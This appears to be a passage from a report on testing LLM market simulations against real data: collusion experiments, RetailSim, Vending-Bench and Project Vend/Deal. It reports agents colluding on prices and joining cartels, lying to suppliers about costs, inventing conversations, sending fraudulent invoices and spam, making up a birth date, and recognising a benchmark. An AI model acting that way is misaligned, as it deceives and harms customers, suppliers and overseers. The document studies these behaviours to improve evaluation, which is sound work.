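A tester can keep the format fixed and still get different results from two instructions that seem to ask for the same thing. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. The market had the same competitive and monopoly prices ($1.47 and $1.92) as in the DeepSeek experiment. The agents saw each other's prices but couldn't communicate. Both versions of the instruction made long-run profit the top priority. One added that the agent "should not take actions which undermine profitability". The other encouraged risky experiments and included the statement that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

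Across 21 runs with each version, both produced prices above the competitive level, but prices under the first were much higher and sometimes exceeded the monopoly price. The remark about selling more at a lower price gave the agents no new information, since agents with the first version said yes all 20 times the researchers asked whether undercutting a competitor increases sales.

Fish and colleagues found part of the explanation by going back to saved runs and having agents set a price again with different notes. Replacing an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war raised its next price by about 4 cents on average. Notes about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. The prompt's wording seems to matter partly because it affects which of these plans an agent writes for itself.

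The researchers also told agents to prefer earlier profit to later profit, which should make collusion less attractive. The average price was $1.685, compared with $1.689 without that instruction. The DeepSeek agents did respond to a similar incentive, but they were a different model and their instruction stated the incentive as a number. Either difference could explain the contrast, so a tester has to recheck how agents respond to incentives for each model and wording.

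Two follow-ups from 2026 had mixed results. In February, Fish and colleagues ran the first version with GPT-5.2, and prices averaged $1.79. This much newer model still set high prices, but the researchers didn't run the second version, so it is unclear whether the wording still matters as much. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, ran both versions with DeepSeek-V3.1, 21 times each. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the first version and 29% with the second. The wording again made a difference, but the average price under the second version was below the competitive level, while GPT-4's had been well above it. The evidence that wording affects prices is stronger than the evidence that LLM agents collude in general.

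Garra then tested a penalty that reduced the profits of agents whose prices stayed high. The average price under the first version fell from $1.73 to $1.51, and the difference between the versions narrowed from 33 cents to 8 and was no longer statistically significant. The penalty may have removed the effect of the wording or only reduced it, because with seven runs per version, a real difference of 8 cents could easily fail to reach significance.

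Our company should therefore run the test with several wordings of its instructions that an employee might consider equivalent, just as it would try several models as the simulated customer. If the full-cost rule helps under one wording and hurts under another, the company can't yet attribute the improvement to the rule.

### Applying the checks to a published result

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested rules against collusion in a market where two firms choose how much to produce of two goods. Left alone, LLM agents tend to divide such a market, with each firm concentrating on one good. On a collusion scale from 0 to 4, the average was 3.10 with no rules, 3.02 with a written ban on collusion, and 1.82 with an automated regulator that issues warnings, fines and suspensions.

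There is good evidence that this drop is not just noise. Each condition has 90 runs, and treating them all as independent gives a p-value of about 5 in a quadrillion. But the runs come from only six combinations of models, so the researchers also compared the six averages. All six fell, and the probability of all six moving in the same direction by chance is 2/64, or 0.031. Even that figure is somewhat optimistic, because the six combinations use only three models and so aren't fully independent. The researchers fixed the regulator's settings before collecting these runs, so they didn't pick the best of several final results.

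The conditions are less well separated because the regulator combines fines with messages in every round that tell the firms what it monitors and how to return to good standing. The main comparison can't show whether the firms responded to the lost profit or to the advice, so the incentive check also remains open. Sending the same messages without fines would help to answer both questions. The regulator also punishes concentration and specialisation, the same two measures used to calculate the collusion scale. A lower score shows that the firms avoided what the regulator punished, but not necessarily that they competed harder.

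The accounting is the weakest part because the results table includes the firms' profits but not the buyers' surplus. The paper's parameters suggest that dividing the market may not hurt buyers. The price of each good is 100 minus half the total quantity, and in the experiment the paper replicates, each firm can make one good for 40 a unit and the other for 50. Ordinary competition between two such firms would produce 73.3 units of each good at a price of 63.33. In that experiment, the firms often each settled on roughly 80 units of one good and 5 of the other, which makes about 85 units of each good at a price of about 57.50. Buyers would pay less than under competition, and the firm with the lower cost would make nearly all of each good.

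The profit figures don't resolve the question either. The paper reports a "profit excess" of 26.63 without rules. With the parameters above, dividing the total profit from a whole run (79,829) by the competitive profit from one round (2,889) and subtracting 1 gives exactly that number. If this is how the researchers calculated it, the figure can't show whether the firms earned more than competitive firms would have earned over the same number of rounds. The average quantities in each condition would show how buyers fared, because their surplus from each good is a quarter of the square of the total quantity.

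## Comparing simulated markets with known patterns in human markets

A simulated market can pass all of Zhu and Chang's checks and still behave unlike real markets. For example, its sellers may pursue profit and its effects may reappear in every run, but its buyers may pay twice what people would. To catch such errors, testers can compare the simulation with patterns that economists have measured in human markets.

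### How the comparison works

The tester picks a known pattern, works out what the simulation should show if it resembles the real market, and checks the simulation's results against data not used to build it. Suppose a supplier raised the price of printer paper by 10% last spring, and our company's employees then ordered 6% fewer boxes. The company could build simulated employees from the orders before the increase, give them the new price and see how much less they order. A fall of 5% or 7% would be good evidence for the simulation. If the company had adjusted the prompts until the fall was 6%, the match would be very weak evidence.

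Economists express this response as the price elasticity of demand:

```
elasticity = percentage change in quantity / percentage change in price
```

For the paper, it is −6/10 = −0.6. Economists often drop the minus sign, so a larger number means that buyers respond more strongly.

Several patterns could serve as a standard. Demand for most goods falls as the price rises, and some groups of buyers respond more than others. In laboratory auctions where people call out bids and offers, prices tend to converge on the level at which supply equals demand. Backus, Blake, Larsen and Tadelis studied haggling over more than 25 million eBay listings and found that people tend to split the difference between the last two offers. If a seller asks $100 for a label printer and the buyer offers $60, $80 should be an unusually common counteroffer. A tester could count how often simulated sellers split the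 difference.

Contamination is a risk here too, because language models were probably trained on text about these well-known patterns. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues avoided this problem in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026) by collecting GPT-5.4's choices between pairs of life stories before the results from human participants were released. Our company's private order records offer similar protection.

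### RetailSim

*What Makes a Sale?* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) presents RetailSim, a simulated home-shopping business, and compares it with several known patterns in human markets. A seller agent writes a sales pitch for a real Amazon product. A buyer agent asks questions and decides whether to buy. After a purchase, the buyer contacts the seller about a problem, such as a damaged parcel, and then writes a review. Personas make the buyers picky or easygoing, price-sensitive or price-indifferent, and rational or emotional. Eight models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, each played both roles.

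To test demand, the researchers changed the prices of eight products. These are the purchase rates across all the models:

| Price change | −10% | −5% | None | +5% | +10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase rate | 64.8% | 61.7% | 57.7% | 57.3% | 56.6% |

Demand falls as the price rises, as it should, but Choi and colleagues don't compare the size of the fall with real sales, and the size looks implausible. A 10% discount raised purchases by 12%, while a 10% increase lowered them by only 2%, which could be chance. If order sizes stayed the same, a shop that raised its prices by 10% would take in about 8% more money (1.10 × 56.6/57.7 = 1.079) and have fewer goods to supply. Real sellers in that position would presumably have raised their prices already. The response to the increase is probably weak partly because the simulated buyer considers a single product and can't switch to a cheaper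 rival.

The purchase rates are also high. Real online shops usually sell to only a few percent of their visitors, although visitors who question a salesperson are more interested in buying than most. When the researchers ran five of the models without personas, GPT-5.4 bought in 51.2% of conversations and Qwen3-235B in 87.3%. A sales forecast would therefore depend heavily on which model plays the customer.

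The simulated buyers responded to price partly because the prompt gave the original price and announced the discount. In a version without personas, the elasticity was 0.89 with these cues and 0.48 when buyers saw only the final price. Real shoppers respond to discount labels too, so this isn't necessarily a fault, but a company that plans to change a price without announcing it should test the change without these cues.

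Prompts also account for the differences between simulated men and women. The men bought men's fashion products more often than the women did (54.6% against 48.3%), and the women bought women's products more often than the men did (55.8% against 32.5%). But the prompt asked buyers whether the product suited someone of their gender. Removing both that question and the personas shrank the differences to about two points, and they were no longer statistically significant. Choi and colleagues accept that the pattern comes from their framework rather than the models. The original result shows that the models followed the prompt, so it isn't evidence that they have learned how men and women shop.

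The test of price sensitivity has the same weakness. Buyers with the price-sensitive persona had an average elasticity of 2.58, and price-indifferent ones 0.76, but the prompt had told the first group that they "care deeply about price" and the second that cost was secondary. When the researchers removed the personas, the original price and the discount announcement, the buyers labelled price-sensitive still responded 2.25 times as strongly as the rest. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the models' own reasoning about prices. That could explain why buyers respond to price at all, but not why two groups with identical prompts differ. Either the label still reached the buyers, perhaps through the earlier conversation about the product, or the gap is an artefact of the calculation. The overall elasticity of 0.81 is also hard to reconcile with 2.58 and 0.76, because the two groups were equally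 large.

Only RetailSim's test of review ratings compares magnitudes with real data. Choi and colleagues took 18,443 Amazon reviews of 120 products and split each product's reviews in half. They gave the simulated buyers an experience based on the text of one half, without the star ratings, and compared the buyers' ratings with the average rating in the other half. For the two models tested, the correlation across products was 0.60, and the simulated averages were 3.96 and 3.86 stars, against a real average of 4.20. RetailSim can therefore distinguish well-liked products from disliked ones moderately well, but only if people have already reviewed them.

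Choi and colleagues also used RetailSim to compare sales pitches. Revenue averaged $6,288 when a model wrote the pitch unaided and $6,701, or 6.6% more, when it followed four principles drawn from a retailer's own scripts. A shop would act on a result like this, but none of the comparisons with real data covers persuasion, so they don't support the result. A retailer could check it by trying both pitches on real customers.

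### Why falling demand is weak evidence

Buyers who make decisions in very different ways can produce a demand curve that slopes downward. Suppose a program gives each customer a random spending limit between $0 and $40, and the customer buys whenever the price is below that limit. At $20, half of the customers buy, and at $22, 45% do. Demand falls as the price rises, even though the program contains no information about the customers or the product.

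Brand, Israeli and Ngwe (2024) got the same pattern from GPT without simulating a market. They described a customer who could buy one of two toothpastes or neither, and asked which, if either, the customer had bought. Demand fell as the price rose and varied with the customer's income. Convergence in auctions has a similar weakness. Gode and Sunder (1993) showed that programs that bid at random, barred only from trading at a loss, capture nearly all the available gains from trade.

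A match between simulated and human markets is good evidence for a simulation only if a bad simulation would probably have failed to match. Testers should therefore compare the sizes of effects, not just their directions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that demand falls as price rises in 99% of good simulations and 90% of bad ones, while 60% of good simulations and 10% of bad ones predict the real elasticity to within a fifth. A tester who starts out 50% confident that a simulation is good should be only 52% confident after seeing demand fall (0.99/(0.99 + 0.90)), but 86% confident after seeing the elasticity match (0.60/(0.60 + 0.10)).

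A mismatch with a known human pattern can be more informative than a match. If simulated employees order more paper when the price goes up, something is almost certainly wrong, so it is still worth checking first whether demand falls as price rises.

### How much simulated buyers would pay

Willingness to pay, the most a buyer would give for something, allows a direct comparison of sizes. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) calculates it for models that act as travel assistants. The models choose between options that differ in price and features, and a choice model like the one in ACES turns the choices into weights:

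```
willingness to pay for a feature = weight of the feature / weight of one dollar saved
```

If a sea view adds 0.6 points to an assistant's score for a hotel room and each dollar saved adds 0.02, the view is worth $30 to the assistant. The dollar values calculated this way for models tended to be higher than those reported for people in the economics literature. An assistant that overvalues features like this would overspend on every trip, even if it always chose the cheaper of two identical rooms.

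Results for other products are mixed. According to the abstract of Brand and colleagues' *Using LLMs for Market Research* (2023), the models' estimates are sometimes comparable to those from human studies but often inaccurate. Another version of the paper describes the estimates as realistic, but adds that training a model on human survey answers didn't help with new product categories or with differences between groups of customers. *Augmenting Survey Data with Generative AI* (2026) examines how much money people would want for giving up various goods. Accuracy also varied between goods and between demographic groups in that study, so a good match for one product doesn't show that the simulation is reliable for another. Background information beyond demographics improved the predictions considerably, while changes to the prompting strategy made little difference.

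A simulation can get the average amount customers would pay right and still lead a shop to set the wrong price. Suppose that half of 100 real customers would pay up to $10 for a desk lamp and the other half up to $30, for an average of $20, while all 100 simulated customers would pay up to $20. A shop relying on the simulation would charge $20 and expect $2,000 in revenue. Only 50 real customers would buy at that price, bringing in $1,000, and the same 50 would bring in $1,500 if the shop charged $30.

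Simulated people tend to be too alike. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, repeated experiments from operations management with models in place of people. The models reproduced most of the effects, but their responses were distributed differently from people's. Kaiser, Kaiser and colleagues (2026), in *Leaving Insight to Digital Twins?*, found that simulated survey respondents captured broad trends but were too positive and varied less than people.

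Changing how models are asked can bring their answers closer to people's. Models asked for a numerical rating tend to choose typical values. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025) instead let models answer in their own words, then converted the text into ratings by comparing it with reference answers. Across 57 product surveys, the results reached 90% of the reliability that people achieve when they answer the same survey twice. This is a strong result for predicting what people say they would buy, which often differs from what they do buy.

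LLM-generated data has also had some success in predicting people's actual choices. Shapira, Madmon and colleagues trained models on such data, and the models effectively predicted human decisions in persuasion games, where one player uses language to influence another's choice.

### Comparing clicks with recorded sessions

Some researchers test simulated shoppers using online shops' logs of what customers click on. They show the model the first part of a customer's session and compare its next action with the customer's.

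Such a score needs a baseline. If 95% of sessions end without a purchase, a program that always predicts "no purchase" is right 95% of the time. Small errors also accumulate over a session. If errors are independent, a simulated shopper that gets 80% of actions right would reproduce a full ten-action session 11% of the time. The digital twins that Sun and colleagues sent to Amazon started with questions somewhat similar to people's (more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1) but then took different routes through the site.

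Duraj and colleagues object that this method rewards mimicry, since a system that predicts the next click correctly may not help anyone find what they need. This is a good objection to grading shopping assistants by their resemblance to past sessions, but a much weaker one for simulated customers, which are meant to imitate people. A greater difficulty for simulated customers is that a log covers only the store as it was. Our company could use a log to check how simulated employees behave on its current ordering page, but not to learn how real employees would react to a new one.

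### Simulated market shares

Market shares are another possible standard. In *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics*, Kim, Salemi and colleagues (2026) studied competition between AI systems that answer factual questions. They first scored seven systems on 500 questions. Ten simulated users then chose among six of them, occasionally trying a different one, and changed their preferences based on whether the answers were correct. After 500 choices, the seventh system was added and the users made another 500.

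The researchers compared each system's market share with a "fair" share proportional to its benchmark score. Qwen3 had the highest score. Before DeepSeek V3.2 entered, Qwen3's fair share was 33.3%, but it got 51.6% of the choices. (The paper's table subtracts 28.9%, the fair share in a market of seven, and so gives a gap of 22.7 points instead of 18.3.)

This gap depends on the definition of "fair". If every user picked the most accurate system, Qwen3 would get the whole market. If shares were proportional to the square of the scores, it would get 51.4%, almost exactly its actual share. The order of the systems changed little before the seventh one entered. GPT-OSS overtook Gemini 2.5 in both markets, and DeepSeek V3.2 overtook Llama 3.3 in one, though those two systems' benchmark scores were only 0.15 points apart.

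Kim and colleagues also suggest that a newcomer has trouble winning its fair share of a market that one system already dominates. Their two scenarios allow a comparison, because each system that entered late in one was present from the start in the other. These are the shares of the last 500 choices:

| System | Entered late | Present from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 36.0% | 57.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 12.0% | 11.6% |

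DeepSeek V3.2 did about as well when it entered the dominated market late as when it had been there from the start, and came within 1.3 points of its fair share. Qwen3 seems to have lost much more by arriving late. Both results are tentative because there were only ten users and apparently one run of each scenario.

Kim and colleagues found all of these differences in the simulation and didn't compare them with real market shares. Their experiment shows that simulated shares can differ from benchmark scores, but not which is the better guide to a real market.

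They do propose ways to find out, in three areas:

1. Queries. The tester compares the simulated users' questions with real logs, or has experts check that they cover the right topics and levels of difficulty.
2. Market participants. The tester changes one thing whose effect is predictable, for example by slowing down one system, and checks that it loses users.
3. Metrics. The tester checks whether a measure such as customer retention can distinguish good systems from bad ones, and whether a system can raise its score without serving users better.

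Their own example would fail the test with the slow system, because the users in it care only about correct answers. Ignoring speed and price doesn't matter if all the systems are equally fast and cheap, but it does in a market where people switch systems because of price or delays.

Kim and colleagues also suggest ranking systems by simulated market share and comparing that ranking with a public one based on downloads or real market share. With only seven systems, the rank correlation would have to be at least about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Downloads also depend on price, licences and publicity, so a low correlation might only mean that the simulation left these out.

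### When people are the wrong standard

Human patterns are the right standard for a simulated party that represents a person, such as an employee who asks for supplies, but they may be the wrong standard when an AI agent will take the person's place. Suppose our company simulates a supplier's sales agent and adjusts it until it splits the difference as often as eBay sellers do. The simulation then predicts that the company will pay about $80 for the label printer. If the supplier's real agent holds out for $95, the prediction is wrong because we adjusted the simulated seller to behave like a human.

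Adjusting a simulation to match people can also remove the faults a tester is looking for. A tester who treated Wadi and Ma's human data as correct might have adjusted the AI shoppers to stop skipping listings in the middle of the page, and never learned that real shopping agents skip them.

An agent that shops for a person should still follow that person's preferences. A travel assistant can read 200 hotel listings in a way no human would, but it shouldn't pay $30 for a view that its user values at $10. The user's preferences are therefore the standard for judging what it buys. Predictions of how it searches and bargains should instead be checked against the behaviour of real agents.

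A test of our company's purchasing system might therefore need two standards. The company can compare the simulated employees with its past orders, and the simulated suppliers with whoever or whatever will answer its messages in practice. If a salesperson will answer them, old email negotiations are good enough for the comparison. If another company's agent will, a few dozen real exchanges with that agent are a better guide than millions of exchanges between humans on eBay.

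## Comparing simulations with agents that handled real goods and money

Some companies have already collected data on real exchanges by letting AI agents run small shops, trade employees' belongings and visit live shopping sites. Researchers have simulated something similar to each of these.

### A vending machine that exists only in software

Backlund and Petersson introduced Vending-Bench in February 2025 to test whether an agent can keep doing easy tasks correctly over a long period. The agent runs a simulated vending machine, ordering stock from suppliers and setting prices. Agents often did worse as a run went on. Some misread deliveries, and some got stuck in "meltdown" loops. A test that ends with one purchase would miss this decline. *AutoVend* (2026), another vending benchmark, adds that a seller's decisions affect its stock and cash long after it makes them.

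The original simulation determined customers' purchases with a formula that used each product's base level of sales, reference price and price elasticity. The agent could lose sales by charging too much, but no customer could ask it for a discount.

### The shop in Anthropic's office

In spring 2025, in an experiment called Project Vend, Andon Labs and Anthropic gave an agent the same job in a real shop. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets and a tablet for checkout. The agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and was nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers over Slack, a workplace chat service. Andon Labs' staff filled the shelves and, without the agent knowing, also played the wholesaler.

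The shop lost money. Anthropic reports that a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. It also gave employees a 25% discount, although nearly all its customers were employees. When an employee pointed this out, the agent said it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

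Some of the shop's failures resemble those in the simulation. Others, including several from a second phase later in 2025, depended on people:

| Failure in the shop | Example | Could the original simulation show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Losing touch with the facts | The agent invented a conversation with a supplier's employee and promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blazer | Yes, the "meltdown" loops are similar |
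| Bad pricing | It sold metal cubes for less than they had cost | Yes, it also bought and priced stock there |
| Giving in to customers | It handed out discount codes and a free tungsten cube | No, customers couldn't talk to it |
| Believing false claims | It accepted a made-up vote count and announced that an employee was now the chief executive | No |
| Overlooking the law | It was ready to fix a price for onions months ahead, which a US law of 1958 forbids | No |

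The trial shows that the last three failures can happen, but it is a poor guide to how often ordinary customers would cause them, because Anthropic's employees were trying to make the agent misbehave.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which the companies switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5. They showed the agent what it had paid for each item, gave it a customer database and a web browser, and told it to research prices and delivery times before answering requests. Weekly losses became rare. Anthropic considers the required research one of the most useful changes.

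A second agent, acting as chief executive, was supposed to keep the shopkeeper disciplined. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The chief executive approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. Both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many of its weaknesses. If our company plans to have one copy of a model approve another copy's orders, it should first check how often the approver rejects bad orders.

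Anthropic also lent both versions of the system to the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom in late 2025 to test them with people it didn't control. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock. Anthropic's own staff had already tested the agent for months, and their interest in tricking it had faded. A period with few problems in a trial may therefore mean only that customers have stopped trying to trick the agent.

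The model, tools, instructions, human oversight and customers' behaviour all changed between the two phases, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the better model. People also prevented some damage. An employee stopped the onion contract, and the agent could not pay for anything without a person. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that none of the company's agents in real shops had made a meaningful profit, even though its team regularly intervened.

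### What the simulation took from the shops

Andon Labs used its experience with real vending machines to design *Vending-Bench 2*. The agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day for its location and tries to end a simulated year with as much money as possible. Suppliers may now quote unreasonable prices, deliver late, send the wrong goods or go out of business. Customers can demand refunds. The agent also has better tools for notes and reminders.

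These were the leading results in late September 2026, together with the newest Claude Opus. Each is an average over five or six runs:

| Model | Developer | Final balance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | $10,937 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | $9,619 |
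| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000. The best model made a quarter of that, although the estimate is a calculation and not a human player's actual result.

The balance also leaves out the cost of running the model. In *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs puts this cost at $810 a run for GPT-6 Astra and $104 for GPT-6 Sol. Subtracting it reduces Astra's lead over Sol from $1,087 to $381.

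The simulated refund demands reproduce only a small part of what happened in the office, where dozens of colleagues could compare notes for months and try again. The agents that ran real shops in 2025 were too generous, whereas in the simulation Andon Labs found the opposite fault, with Opus 5.5 refusing customers' refunds and Grok 4.7 refusing most of them. The change may be due to the newer models or to the instructions, which in the simulation make the final bank balance all that counts. To find out which matters, a tester could give the same 2026 model both sets of instructions, with people as the customers.

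Some of the simulated profits also came from lying. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, and the competitor matched the false price. Andon Labs counts such a statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or its recorded reasoning shows that it invented the number. A real wholesaler might believe the lie too, but it might also know its rival's prices or stop dealing with a customer it caught lying. The simulation therefore gives good evidence that these models will lie to suppliers, but weaker evidence that lying would increase a real business's profits.

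In a version of the simulation where several agents compete at one location, they can also email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes GPT-5.6 Sol proposing a minimum price and soon selling below it. Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, so a finding about one model version may not hold for the next.

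### Fifteen real businesses, and no profits

A real business has to find its customers, whereas a simulated machine has them from the first day. Andon Labs tested this in *Make Me a Million-Bench*, where three models each started five online businesses of their own design. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card and a browser, and the rules banned unsolicited sales messages. The businesses opened on November 30, 2026.

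| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first without selling anything. It had calculated that doing nothing would be the most profitable strategy. *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, attributes that conclusion more to pessimism than to data. An agent that spent nothing would have beaten all three, much as an agent that returned empty replies beat GPT-4o on τ-bench's airline tasks.

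Little separates the first two models in the results for individual businesses. Fable lost $113 more per business than Astra did, with a standard error of about $88, and one business that printed funeral programmes accounts for half of Fable's losses. The gap between Astra and Neon is $167, with a standard error of about $54, and is less likely to be chance. Three days is also a short time to recover startup costs.

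Advertising was the main expense that the vending simulation leaves out. All 12 sales came from Google ads. Fable turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people.

Fable's record shows that a simulated ranking may not predict real sales. In November, the same outlet reported in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) that Fable 5.2 had come twelfth on Vending-Bench 2. The model recognised the test, recalled details from the published paper and suspected that the other parties were fake. It placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale prices. Yet with real customers, it made 11 of the 12 sales. The two tests require different skills, so the contrast doesn't prove that suspicion caused the low rank. But a company choosing a model by its simulated rank would probably have rejected the only one that sold steadily.

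Fable also refused to enter a false birth date on a sign-up form, while Neon twice made one up. Models behaved much worse in a trial with fewer rules, run by the start-up Bottleneck Labs and described in *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026). Each of seven models had $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices totalling $12,431 for work it hadn't done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. The agents earned no revenue, spent about $360 on purchases and cost about $2,800 to run.

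Andon Labs has also opened larger premises. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) covers a café in Stockholm whose agent had a lease, a budget and full authority over operations. Slashdot describes a visit four months later to the company's San Francisco store, which had no customers and was losing money. An AI-run café is a novelty, which can attract customers regardless of how well the agent manages it. Neither account compares the business with a similar one run by people, so they can't show what the agents contributed.

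### Sixty-nine employees and four copies of a market

For *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic built a classified-ads market in which agents traded employees' actual belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 volunteers for less than ten minutes each about what they would sell, what they wanted and what prices they would accept. Each volunteer had a $100 budget. After the interviews, agents posted listings and bargained over Slack, and nobody could intervene.

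Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, with the same people and goods. In runs A and D, Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone. In runs B and C, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Participants rated the results of all four runs before learning that run A was the real one. The 186 deals in run A were worth just over $4,000, and participants then met to exchange the goods.

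The repeated runs separate the model's effect from that of the goods. If Opus sells a lamp for more than Haiku sells a bicycle, the difference may come from the goods. If both sell the same bicycle for the same owner, the model is a much more likely cause. Anthropic estimated the effect on price from all 782 deals:

```
price = item's usual price + difference between runs
        + $2.68 if Opus sells − $2.45 if Opus buys
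```

These amounts matter because the median price was $12, but they are smaller than a simple comparison of averages suggests. Opus sellers got $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, a gap of $5.55. The formula attributes $2.45 of this gap to the buyer's model. The rest may come from differences in the goods sold, or from an extra advantage Opus has when selling to a weaker buyer.

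This design still has two problems. Anthropic acknowledges that because the agents chose which deals to make, Opus may have looked for better opportunities as well as bargaining harder. The agents in one market also compete for the same goods. People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku, but some of those deals might otherwise have gone to Haiku's users, so giving everyone Opus might not add two deals per person.

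Project Deal's price results agree with those from the negotiation arena A2A-NT, except that using a weak model cost sellers far more than buyers in A2A-NT, while the two effects were almost equal in Project Deal. This difference is a reason not to assume that A2A-NT's imbalance holds in other markets, but it doesn't refute the A2A-NT result, because the models and goods were different.

### Did people notice the worse agent?

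Participants gave deals by Opus and Haiku almost the same average fairness ratings, 4.05 and 4.06. The seven-point scale had 4 as its fair midpoint, and each end meant that the deal had wronged a different side. If the ends of the scale stood for buyer and seller, these averages could hide a real difference between the models. Deals that favored Opus agents too much as sellers would push the average one way, and deals that favored them too much as buyers would push it the other way, leaving it near 4.

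The ranking of whole runs is easier to interpret. Of 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 (61%) preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. The 95% interval for the Opus share is roughly 42 to 76%, which is consistent with people noticing no difference, but also with a preference for Opus of about three to one. The study supports the modest conclusion that our company can't rely on employees' satisfaction to reveal when an agent overpays by a few dollars.

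In Project Deal, aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on sales or prices. Buyers who asked for hard bargaining paid an estimated $0.56 more, but the reported p-value implies a 95% interval from about −$3.30 to $4.50, which doesn't rule out a saving as large as the one from using Opus. People also chose their own instructions, as in the public prompt competition, so other differences between them could have affected the result. Project Deal doesn't overturn the competition's finding that prompts matter, which came from far more negotiations and a much wider range of prompts.

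### Why the real run can't measure the effect of real stakes

Runs A and D used the same model for everyone, and Anthropic set up the bargaining in the same way in both. Only A led to an exchange of goods, but the exchange took place after the bargaining, so it could not influence the agents' messages. A difference between A and D would therefore reflect chance rather than an effect of real stakes on the agents' behavior.

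Measuring the effect of real stakes would require a difference between runs that the agents or their owners could react to. Anthropic could have told the agents in some runs that people would carry out the deals, and told the agents in other runs that nobody would. It could also have let owners approve each deal, since people may look more closely at a purchase they will have to pay for.

The exchange tested whether the agent knew what its user wanted, which a simulation usually assumes. One participant's agent bought a snowboard identical to one he already owned. In a simulated market that assigned him a high value for that model, the purchase would have counted as a success. An agent buying for our company could make the same mistake by ordering a label printer like the one we already have.

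Forty-six percent of participants said they would pay for such a service, but they were volunteers from an AI company trading with colleagues. Strangers would have more reason to exaggerate an item's condition or fail to show up.

### When a task moves to a live website

The WebShop agents of 2022 performed only a few percentage points worse on Amazon and eBay than in the mock store. But De Valois-Franklin and colleagues say that on later live-site benchmarks, such as Online-Mind2Web and ClawBench, agents complete far fewer tasks than earlier results had suggested. Such a gap reflects both the agents' own mistakes and sites that block them or leave out facts they need.

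Their benchmark separates the causes by fixing the task and varying the merchant. Besides the survey of hundreds of sites, they examined four large merchants in detail in September 2026. Each task specified a product or service, a firm budget and a refund or cancellation condition:

| Merchant | Did it let a browser agent that identified itself read the offer? | What its pages left unclear |
|---|---|---|
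| Airline | No | Whether a cancelled booking gets a full refund |
| Resort | No | The total, because the price gave no basis for tax |
| Subscription service | Yes | The hardware price, shipping and tax |
| Hotel | No | A nightly fee for the chosen dates, and the cancellation terms |

An AI-assisted browser on a person's own device, with that person approving each step, could read all three sites that had blocked the others. A vendor that demonstrates its agent in an employee's browser may therefore reach suppliers that would block the same agent running on a server.

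No agent could have confirmed that any of the four offers met its conditions. At the resort, however, an agent could reject the offer without knowing the total, because the clearly stated cancellation rule already broke one of the conditions. Rejecting that offer is correct, but it would be scored as a failure if only completed bookings counted as successes. One AI assistant graded these single observations, so they illustrate the problem but don't measure how common it is.

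The researchers also report how much a score depends on missing evidence:

```
observed score = passed / (passed + failed)
lowest score   = passed                (every unknown test fails)
highest score  = passed + unknown      (every unknown test passes)
```

The three quantities on the right are shares of the total weight. The hotel and the subscription service both had an observed score of 50%. The declared agents could not reach 85% of the evidence for the hotel, so its true score could be anywhere from 7.5% to 92.5%. For the subscription service, the range was 45% to 55%.

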